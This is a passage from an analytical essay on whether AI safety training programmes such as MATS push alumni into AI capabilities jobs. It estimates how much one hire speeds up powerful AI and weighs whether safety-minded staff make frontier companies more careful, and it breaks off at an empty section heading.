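MATS responded to the charge in 2023 by arguing that most of its fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally chose people who already worked in the field. MATS also advertised mainly through AI safety channels and paid much less than an industry internship, which should deter people who mainly want a lucrative career.

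Some evidence came a few months later in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, in which Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked the 63 fellows of that cohort what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. About 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment, 24% doing alignment research alone, 13% doing it with a mentor, and 13% taking classes. One fellow would probably have looked for a research engineering job at an AI lab, but admitted this might not have been realistic.

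These answers fit the claim that most fellows were already technical people, but they don't show that most were heading for capabilities work. They cover only one winter, and a physics student who would have spent it in class could have gone into almost any field afterwards.

"AI or machine learning" is also too broad a category for a funder's purpose. In the same 2023 post, MATS dismissed most capabilities research as "pointless stuff like image generation". Someone who would have spent a career on image generation might instead join a pretraining team because of a MATS project and a mentor's reference. A funder worried about faster progress towards dangerous systems would see that as a large change, but MATS's test would count it as no change because the person works in machine learning either way.

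The claim also affects the programme's credit for safety hires. Their technical backgrounds don't reduce that credit much, since someone who would have built advertising software and now studies deceptive models is a clear success. But MATS also said that it recruits people who already worry about AI risk, and many of them would have found safety work by another route. In the winter survey, up to 37% of fellows expected to do alignment research that season even without MATS. If a funder doesn't count capabilities hires against the programme because these people had already chosen their direction, it has to give the programme less credit for safety hires for the same reason. Out of 80 alumni in safety, perhaps 50 would have got there unaided, which leaves credit for 30.

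In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters treated this as perhaps the most important number in the report, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The programme might then be reporting its skill at choosing people as the effect of its training.

The 30% figure is good evidence that these alumni were strongly motivated, which makes a later move into capabilities for the salary less likely, but it is weak evidence of where they would be working if MATS had turned them down. Rocket and colleagues had found a similar figure, 35%, in an earlier survey and followed up with some of the alumni who had named low amounts. Several had savings, other funding or a job to return to, and some pointed out that MATS also provided housing, food and an office. The alumni answered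 once they knew what the fellowship was worth to them, and the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Being willing to come without pay also doesn't mean that someone could manage without the programme. Someone who would give up three months' income for a mentor may do so because they can't find one elsewhere.

### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

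Working out what a programme caused requires comparing its participants with similar people who did not take part. In 2026, Thomas-Walters audited the published evidence of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants. Two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. BlueDot advertised that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or saying how many graduates it had counted.

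The audit covered only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its largest funder had investigated the programme in detail without releasing the results. Another provider, ML4Good, responded by publishing its own assessment, which included a response rate and costs, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the programme's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and uses what the marginal fellow adds as the standard, rather than raw counts of outcomes.

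Thomas-Walters proposed a near-miss comparison, which uses records that programmes already have. It could include capabilities jobs as one of the outcomes.

1. The programme takes the scores from a past admissions round and picks out the applicants just above and just below the line.
2. Before anyone looks at careers, the evaluators publish their definitions of safety and capabilities work and choose a date for the check, such as 18 months after the decision.
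3. Someone who doesn't know who was admitted looks up each person's job on that date, mostly from public profiles, and classifies it.
4. The evaluators compare the two groups. If 10% of those admitted and 5% of those rejected do capabilities work, the programme added about five such people per 100 places near the line. If the percentages are the other way round, it diverted five.

The result is the number of people the programme pushed into capabilities work minus the number it diverted away from it. Funders need this net figure, but it can't be used to work out either number separately. Applicants supplied their data for another purpose, so programmes would need either fresh consent from them or a documented legal basis for using it.

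The method depends on the two groups being alike, and MATS's data give some support for that. MATS (2026) analysed its application records and concluded that selection is "fundamentally noisy". In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and described fine ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork. Only admitted fellows have ratings, so this is indirect evidence about rejected applicants. Still, if MATS can hardly tell its best applicants apart, the last applicant admitted is probably similar to the first one rejected.

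MATS doesn't have a single admission cutoff, however. Each research stream ranks its own applicants, and in winter 2023–24 mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The natural near-miss group is the waiting list, which MATS says had 63 people in summer 2026, when it made 126 offers. Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants that summer had applied before. If a quarter of the near-misses later got in, a true difference of 5 percentage points would be measured as 3.75, and near-misses who joined similar programmes would reduce it further. Evaluators can correct for this if they record which programmes each applicant eventually took part in.

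A lottery would make the admitted and rejected groups more alike. A commenter on the audit suggested that MATS run one round in which it chose at random among its best applicants, which might show, for example, that fewer of those admitted go into capabilities. If 200 strong applicants competed for 100 places, chance alone would decide who got in, so any later difference between the groups larger than chance would explain would come from the programme. The commenter admitted that this would be hard on the strongest candidates. Another thought it could be fair if the programme announced the rules in advance, and proposed a certificate for people who qualified but lost the draw.

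Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and objected that there is no time for a lottery, since every cohort counts and the most valuable results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors are also an obstacle, because they are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept people picked at random. These are serious objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters answered that they favour the near-miss comparison, which uses past decisions and requires nothing from mentors or current fellows.

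Kidd also said that MATS aims to get people into safety careers sooner, and does not expect to have been necessary for every hire. An evaluator can account for this by measuring how long participants take to get their first safety job. Capabilities jobs should then be treated the same way. If the programme brought someone into a pretraining team a year earlier than they would otherwise have joined, it caused one year of that work, not a whole career.

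Most of the good may come from a few exceptional people, which is a harder problem. Rocket and colleagues, including Kidd, wrote that most of MATS's expected impact lies in its most promising applicants, and a commenter from ML4Good said that a cohort of 15 is run mainly for the best three. A near-miss comparison leaves out those three, because nobody like them gets rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff. This is plausible but untested. A near-miss comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

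Frontier companies want the strongest engineers, so the fellows whom a programme pushes into pretraining teams may be near the top of the cohort. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line could miss this harm and find no effect on capabilities hiring, because it measures the programme's effect only on applicants near the line.

### How many people a study would need

Capabilities jobs are rare among alumni, so a study needs many participants to detect a programme's effect on them. By the usual standards, a study should have at most a 1 in 20 chance of finding a difference where none exists, and a 4 in 5 chance of detecting a real one. Meeting those standards when the rates are 5% and 10% takes about 435 people in each group. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates.

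| Outcome | Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 5% | 10% | 435 |
| Capabilities work | 10% | 15% | 686 |
| Capabilities work | 5% | 15% | 141 |
| Safety work | 60% | 80% | 82 |

With the 63 people on the MATS waiting list and 63 who only just got in, a study would detect a difference between 5% and 10% doing capabilities work less than one time in five. That difference would be about three people in one group and six in the other, a gap that luck could easily produce. MATS could add earlier rounds, since it has application records for five cohorts. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists about 7,000 applications across them, but too few of the applicants were near the cutoff for admission. A group of 435 admitted fellows would be more than two-thirds of everyone who had taken part in MATS by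 September 2026, and most of them would not be marginal cases. ARENA, with 27 participants in a round, would need 17 rounds to reach 435, even if the study included every participant.

Programmes would therefore have to pool their data and agree on what counts as a capabilities job. The pooled result would be an average, so it would not show a funder whether MATS pushes people into capabilities work while another programme steers them away from it. The effect on safety hires is much easier to study. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% takes only 82 people in each group, so a single large programme could measure its effect on safety hires years before anyone measured its effect on capabilities.

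One commenter on the audit pointed out that a study with fewer than 435 people in each group can still improve a funder's decision, provided nobody treats an inconclusive result as proof of no effect. Suppose a pooled study had 200 people in each group and found that 10% of those admitted and 5% of those rejected went into capabilities work. The plausible range for the programmes' effect would run from roughly zero to ten extra capabilities workers per 100 places. That result wouldn't settle whether the programmes do any harm of this kind, but it would make it hard to argue that they divert many people near the admission line away from capabilities work.

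## How much alumni in capabilities jobs speed up AI

If a year of MATS fellows adds six or seven people to capabilities work, the harm depends on how much sooner they make powerful AI arrive. Powerful AI here means AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, since after that point an extra human researcher hardly matters. A reasonable central estimate is that an ordinary hire makes powerful AI arrive about 16 minutes sooner, with a range from under a minute to about five hours. People who found companies can speed up AI far more and need a separate estimate.

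The calculation multiplies the time remaining by the hire's share of the research workforce, then discounts the result for diminishing returns. With 10,000 researchers and two years to go, one more person adds 0.01% to the workforce. If 1% more research labour makes progress 0.3% faster, the hire makes it 0.003% faster, which shortens the two years by about half an hour. That figure falls by roughly half if the calculation also allows for the research that AI now does.

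### How many researchers there are

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, as Business Chief reported in *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Both numbers include lawyers, salespeople and other staff who don't do research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI were in sales and related work, which suggests that these other staff are a large group. If between a quarter and a half of the combined 13,300 people do research or build the systems used in training, the two companies have roughly 3,300 to 6,700 people in those jobs.

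Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers add to this total, but their staff numbers are harder to compare. Epoch AI points out that a count of Google DeepMind's staff can leave out support workers elsewhere in Google whose counterparts at OpenAI would be included. A rough guess for the total is 10,000 staff, with a reasonable range of 5,000 to 20,000.

AI companies keep their methods secret, so perhaps only the leading company's staff affect how fast AI advances. If five companies have 2,000 researchers each, an alumnus at the leading company would then be one of 2,000 researchers who matter instead of one of 10,000, a share five times as large. But the alumnus has only a one in five chance of working there, so the average share is the same as if the staff of all five companies mattered.

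Expert 8 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the number of researchers by 1 in 6,000. That is close to the range used here, but largely by coincidence, since many of those authors had nothing to do with frontier models. Expert 8 did not convert this share into an amount of time.

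Each hire makes up a smaller share of the workforce as a company grows. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. At OpenAI's rate, the workforce nearly doubles every year, so someone who stayed for five years would contribute as much in total as they would in 1.4 years at their starting share.

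### Diminishing returns and computing power

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and hiring more people doesn't provide more computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports AI researchers' views on a future in which AI supplies abundant research labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress. One said that experiments were already waiting for machines, so more labour would not speed up progress enormously.

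Spending gives a rough idea of how much labour matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter, according to Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). Staff account for about 15% of the combined bill. In the simplest economic model of a well-run firm, 1% more staff raises output by that share of 1%, so progress would be about 0.15% faster. The figure is crude, because much of the computing serves customers and many of the staff do no research.

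A higher estimate comes from Anthropic's use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 agents worked six hours there for every hour an employee worked. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (discussed in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. If an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, labour rose sevenfold, so each 1% increase in labour sped up progress by 0.27%. If an agent's hour is worth only a quarter of a person's, labour rose 2.5-fold and the figure is 0.58%.

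Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts only slightly against the lowest estimates, because Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling every year, so the extra labour always had new machines to use. A range of 0.1% to 0.6% faster progress for each 1% increase in researchers, with 0.3% in the middle, covers all of these estimates. At 0.3%, ten times as many researchers would make progress twice as fast.

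### What the agents leave for a new hire

Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. How much a new researcher adds depends on whether the agents' work is limited by human attention or by computing power. Wilmers and colleagues found that the limit was human attention. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. A new researcher who supervises another set of agents therefore contributes as much as an existing employee. But if the company has no spare computing power to run more agents, the newcomer adds one worker's labour to a company that already has seven workers' worth for each employee, and the contribution falls to a seventh.

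Alumni fresh from a training programme may be nearer the lower end. In July 2026, The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. Junior positions have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Future rates of entry into capabilities jobs may therefore be lower than past ones, at least for people without much experience.

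### The estimate for an ordinary hire

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios for advanced AI, now think AI will probably replace the best human researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the current acceleration continued, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a year. A funder who finds this too fast can assume a longer period, which makes each hire's effect larger.

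| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at frontier companies | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Gain in speed from 1% more research labour | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Time until powerful AI | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Part of the effect that remains alongside AI agents | One seventh | Half | All |
| Powerful AI arrives earlier by | 23 seconds | 16 minutes | 5 hours |

The five-hour figure holds only if every assumption is wrong in the same direction, and it ignores growth in the workforce. If the workforce doubled every year, the figure would fall to about one and a half hours. None of the results includes the discount for replacement.

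In the central case of six or seven extra people, each year of MATS fellows brings powerful AI forward by less than two hours in total, after applying that discount and the caused share. In the pessimistic case of 14 people at five hours each, the total is about three days. Counting the people the programme diverted from capabilities work would lower both totals, perhaps below zero.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but progress is accelerating, and the effect of a head start depends on why. If better AI is speeding up research, a day gained now remains a day, because every later step also comes a day sooner. If the cause is a growing supply of chips, the head start shrinks, because it doesn't make the chips arrive any sooner. Once the field is moving twice as fast, a day's worth of today's progress saves only half a day.

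A bigger problem is that some researchers are much more productive than others. Expert 9 wrote that talent in the field is extremely concentrated and that the top people are single-handedly responsible for large amounts of progress. The companies seem to agree, since Fortune (2026) described elite researchers moving between rivals for life-changing pay. Someone ten times as productive as the average researcher would bring powerful AI forward by almost three hours in the central case.

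Expert 11 mentioned a more extreme possibility, that an alumnus has a stroke of genius that brings artificial general intelligence forward by six months. If each alumnus has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an insight, the average speed-up rises by 26 minutes, which is more than the central estimate of 16 minutes for ordinary work. Nobody knows the real chance. The central estimate is for a typical hire, and a few exceptional people could make the true average higher.

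### Anthropic's six-week delay, for scale

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the group's Eli Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

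Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones the arrival of a dangerous system by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continued. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei considered the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still hardly change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system.

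We can't get one employee's effect by dividing 2 to 3 days by the size of the pretraining team, because the delay changed when Anthropic would use its computers while the staff kept working. An employee also contributes for years rather than six weeks. The comparison is useful mainly as a check on large claims. If postponing a whole pretraining run at a leading company moves the date by a couple of days, an ordinary engineer is very unlikely to move it by weeks. On the central estimate, it would take about 230 extra hires to cancel the delay.

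*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. This is close to the reverse of hiring people for capabilities work. If these employees stay in their new jobs, the central estimate implies a delay of about a day, not counting anything they achieve there.

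### What an earlier arrival costs

Losing even 16 minutes of preparation may matter a great deal. Suppose that ten more years of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 10 percentage points, with each year contributing equally. Losing 16 minutes would then raise the chance by about 1 in 3.3 million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from one ordinary hire would be about 2,400 lives.

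Earlier arrival would also bring the benefits sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that he hopes AI will cure most major diseases (Amodei, 2026). About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI quickly halved that number, getting it 16 minutes sooner would save about 900 lives. On these invented numbers the harm is larger than the benefit, but the two would be equal if ten years of preparation reduced the risk by just under four percentage points. Someone who also counts the future generations lost in an extinction would see net harm even if the reduction were much smaller.

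Expert 3 thought the harm of hastening AI completely outweighed side benefits such as insight into current research or influence on colleagues. Expert 3 reasoned that some safety work has to happen in sequence, so adding people can't make up for lost years. As an illustration, Expert 3 imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve if all the work were done before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, or 10 years if it were all done afterwards, in a world that survives for only 5 years after AGI is invented. Those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half needs 10 years of work beforehand, and each year sooner that AGI arrives removes one of those years. Expert 3 made an exception for advances that follow necessarily from the most urgent alignment research, provided the researchers keep them private.

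Expert 5 saw no existing plan for preventing artificial general intelligence from destroying the world, and objected most strongly to spreading progress, for example by publishing new methods, releasing models openly, or making AI companies look so profitable that others start their own. "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting", Expert 5 wrote. Frontier companies have become more secretive since then. Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing commercially sensitive research, according to Business Report, so an alumnus there now gives less away to competitors. But Expert 5 recommended jobs at companies that don't push the limits of capabilities at all, which still rules out a pretraining team at a frontier company.

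By 2026 more people were arguing for delay in public. Katja Grace wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding the risk of stopping too much. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible. Even Amodei wrote in September that capabilities had to advance more slowly so work on preventing harm could keep up, though he still opposed a full stop.

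These are arguments for a slowdown of months or years that gives companies and governments time to act. They justify treating a 16-minute speed-up as proportionately harmful only if the benefits of delay build up fairly evenly. If those benefits depend on a treaty or law that takes years to agree, most hires will make no difference, but a very few might take away the last day needed. The average harm per hire can still be the same, just as small pay changes affect how many people an industry employs even though most people don't respond to them.

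Expert 4 judged the good and bad effects of faster AI progress to be similar in size. Faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, for regulation, and for people who care about safety to reach senior posts. It also leaves less time for international politics to change, which could be good or bad. But it may mean that fewer organisations are able to build powerful AI when it first becomes possible, which would make agreement between them easier. Expert 4 also counted the skills that safety-minded people acquire and the support for safety they can build inside companies, but these benefits come from holding the job rather than from faster progress.

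The hope that reaching powerful AI sooner would mean fewer competitors looks weaker than it did in 2023. Several American companies are now within a few months of each other, and Amodei estimated that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Even if powerful AI arrived slightly sooner, there would still be many competitors.

Expert 6 described another possible benefit of speed. Spending more now could prevent a sudden jump in capabilities later. If companies spend much less on training than they can afford, they build up a "spending overhang", which they spend all at once when they realise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. Spending earlier reduces the overhang and gives the world longer to study and adapt to models nearly as powerful as AGI. Expert 6 saw limits to the argument, because larger training runs also require work on the bottlenecks to AGI, and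 much alignment research doesn't need the strongest models.

People now use a version of this argument against a pause, warning that chips and ideas would pile up until it ended. Advocates of a pause reply that a pause with that result would have failed, and that a good one would be designed to avoid it. The argument is now a much weaker reason to take a capabilities job. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so it is holding back little spending. The argument also never fitted most research jobs well, because an engineer who makes training more efficient lets the company do more with every dollar it has yet to spend, which makes the potential jump bigger.

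Expert 10 thought that people worried about AI risk paid too much attention to speeding up capabilities, because one engineer's effect is usually small and easily outweighed. Expert 8 similarly thought that having less time mattered little for safety compared with being better prepared near the critical period. This was a reasonable defence of taking a capabilities job in early 2023. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the critical period has begun, and people starting capabilities jobs now are speeding up AI during the period Expert 8 wanted to prepare for. Each hire shortens the time available by less than when the deadline was distant, but the lost time may matter more.

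### Founders

A company founder can hire thousands of people, attract billions of dollars and push competitors to move faster. If a new company brought powerful AI forward by three months, the central estimate implies that it would have the same effect as more than 8,000 ordinary hires, or well over a thousand years of MATS cohorts at their present size. If a year's fellows had more than about a 1 in 1,300 chance of producing such a founder because of the programme, the expected speed-up from founders would exceed that from all the year's ordinary hires combined. A new company today would have to catch up with competitors that spend billions of dollars every quarter, so the chance is probably lower than it was a decade ago, but we can't tell whether it is below 1 in 1,300.

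One precedent is the founding of the companies that now lead the field. In the 2026 discussion under Asya Bergal's essay on capacity-building, one commenter suggested that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, "loosely construed", results of earlier work to get people interested in catastrophic risks from AI. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but thought that if they did, capacity-building had probably done far more harm than good so far.

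Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. Habryka argued that if a funder holds capacity-building responsible for everything that grew out of it, the funder must count the benefits just as broadly. These include a long public record of taking AI risks seriously for altruistic reasons, and a community that people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration the companies had caused.

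Bergal mostly agreed. Bergal expected that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less useful time to prepare, and doubted that AI would have arrived late enough to give society much more time to improve.

The reply is right that a funder can't consistently blame a broad movement for Anthropic and then credit it only with the jobs its programmes list. But whether the total is positive depends on how much later these companies, or others like them, would have appeared without the movement, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate. A defence of the movement as a whole also doesn't show that every programme within it does good. Habryka thought some kinds of capacity-building were predictably very bad, especially those that channel people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power.

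Anthropic's founder wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that leading the field makes it easier to pull other companies towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies trying to lead, but that depends on how much the company has influenced its competitors.

The three companies all existed before MATS took its first fellows in late 2021, so today's training programmes did not contribute to their founding. The companies are still a warning for these programmes, because some MATS alumni also start companies.

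Mechanize is a more recent case of people leaving a group that safety donors supported to do work that speeds up AI. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to do jobs by trial and reward, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Epoch is a research group, not a training programme, so Mechanize's founders shouldn't be counted as alumni. But their case shows that a grant can help people build expertise and a reputation that they later use for a purpose the donor may oppose. A supplier like Mechanize can also help several AI companies at once, although others sell similar training environments and the AI companies can build their own.

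## Whether safety-minded staff make AI companies safer

An ordinary hire speeds up the arrival of powerful AI so little that making the company even slightly more cautious could outweigh the harm. But there is little sign that junior engineers on capabilities teams make their companies more cautious. When employees have changed what a frontier AI company does, they have usually been executives, safety staff who quit to speak out, or hundreds of people acting together. A funder should assume that a typical alumnus in a capabilities job has almost no influence on safety. The skills that some of them later bring to safety work are a more promising benefit.

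### What an insider could achieve

The most common hope is that safety-minded staff will influence their colleagues and, through them, the company's decisions. Career advisers have become less confident of this. In its 2023 guidance, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages of working there. It thought that only very senior people would influence many specific decisions, but that any good employee could become part of the organisation's "conscience". 80,000 Hours removed this advantage from the list in its 2024 revision. Koehler now treats influence on a company's culture as a bonus for people who have another good reason to take the job, and warns that arguing badly for caution can make colleagues less convinced of it.

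Knowing nothing else about a person, Expert 4 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours would favour their taking a capabilities job to lobby for work on AI risk if the job was very senior, but oppose it if the job was junior. A chief scientist can decide which projects get computing power, while a new engineer can only try to persuade someone who decides. Engineers do get promoted, but if powerful AI arrives in 2027, people starting now have little time to reach senior jobs.

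Safety researchers have debated how much ten worried employees could do at a company that is rushing and doesn't take the danger seriously. Optimists think managers would tolerate measures that need few resources and don't get in anyone's way, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the computing power, or 3% if their projects were easy to justify. One sceptic expected about 0.3%, and thought that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder.

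Events at OpenAI support the sceptic. The company publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Koehler writes that the team reportedly never got it. That team worked on safety full-time under well-known researchers, whereas an engineer on a pretraining team would have to push for safety measures in spare moments.

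That engineer may have some advantages over safety staff. A participant in an online debate about these jobs argued that capabilities staff see more of what the company is building, and that colleagues find their worries harder to dismiss. This is plausible, but the participant gave no example of it working.

Insiders can also warn the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned and published a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. It had more than 150 million views within days, according to *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 智通财经. Rank matters less for this than for lobbying, because the public will listen to anyone with first-hand knowledge. But most people can do it only once, by leaving. Confidentiality agreements also limit what they can reveal, and a junior engineer may know little beyond one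 project.

Learning skills is the benefit that most favours junior people. Expert 1 thought that an early-career engineer probably gains enough from working at a frontier company to outweigh the harm of a small contribution to capabilities. Expert 1 believed this held even on many views that treat capabilities work as clearly harmful, and expected that some people could shift their work towards safety after joining.

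All of this depends on the person later using the skills for safety. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, an appeal to staff at frontier companies, names two former OpenAI employees who went on to do influential work. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. But Leung had led governance work at OpenAI and Kokotajlo had researched policy, so neither case shows that capabilities work prepares people for safety work. John Schulman is a closer example. He co-founded OpenAI and helped lead the training of its chat models, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He left within a year and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer.

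The benefit also shrinks as powerful AI gets nearer. If it is two years away, an engineer who spends one year learning has only one left to use the skills. Koehler adds that people can learn many of the same things at government institutes, nonprofits and universities. Koehler is also wary of any plan to do harm now in order to do good later, because people can use such plans to excuse almost anything.

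Finally, a careful person may fill a post that a less careful person would otherwise hold. On the central estimate, only four or five of the 11 people a year who take capabilities jobs because of MATS displace somebody, and only they can make the workforce more careful in this way. If more of the 11 displace somebody, the gain in carefulness is larger and the effect on the pace of AI is smaller, so a defender of these jobs can reasonably claim both advantages. But the workforce gains only if the displaced person was less careful and the post involves decisions where care makes a difference, and an engineer who makes training code run faster seldom makes such decisions.

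### What the job could cost

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, thinks that even safety jobs at these companies do harm. Ellen argues that companies use alignment research to look careful, which helps them resist stricter regulation and attract idealistic engineers who then work on something else. On this view, career advisers make things worse by recommending the jobs. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some were for product engineers or IT support. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs but kept listing the companies, because it disagreed that safety research there does more harm than good.

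Nobody has measured how much respectability a company gains from its safety staff. Those staff can also damage its reputation by resigning, because the public notices when insiders leave. A pretraining engineer who once did a safety fellowship has little effect either way, since few regulators will ever hear that the company employs them. A well-known person matters more. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles that guide its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) tried to prevent readers from taking the move as an endorsement by setting out his reservations in 10,000 words, something most people don't do when they change jobs. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private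 company should be able to impose such a risk.

Value drift is a gradual change in what a person cares about or believes, caused by their surroundings rather than by argument. Expert 4 thought it was the danger people most underestimate. In Expert 4's example, someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among the researchers and comes to admire the systems. They end up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without having heard any argument that would have convinced them at the start.

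Expert 1 had noticed that people at companies that do capabilities work tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and put much of this down to conformity and wishful thinking. But optimists may also be more willing to join these companies, and some people may become optimistic for good reasons after working closely with the models. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, but refused to promise that nothing he learned there would change his mind.

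There is also evidence that concern can survive inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Many had worked in the industry for years. But the signatories could keep their jobs and keep building the systems they were warning about, so drift might affect what people are willing to do more than what they say they believe.

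A person's work can also drift away from safety. Koehler had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead. An alumnus who accepts may intend to move to safety later, but Expert 1 warned that people in this position never do so out of inertia, because the job is comfortable and promotions keep coming. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about people who spend part of their careers inside these companies and part outside.

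Pay strengthens that inertia. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, roughly nine times what MATS pays its fellows. Part of the pay is equity, which employees receive only if they stay long enough. Senior staff are best placed to make decisions that improve safety but cost the company money, and they also have the most to lose from those decisions because they usually hold the most equity.

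One Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on what they argued for inside the company, and that friends, status and the pleasure of having inside information were stronger sources of bias. Another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Neither had data. If the employee is right, paying safety staff in cash instead of equity would remove only a small part of their bias.

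The money can also do good. According to the same discussion, Anthropic matches donations by relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity. Someone with $1 million in shares could give $500,000 and direct $2 million to charity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their equity, so someone with the same holding could turn $250,000 into $500,000. But none of this money has to go to AI safety, and someone who plans to donate their shares has an unselfish reason to want the company to succeed.

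### What happened when staff objected

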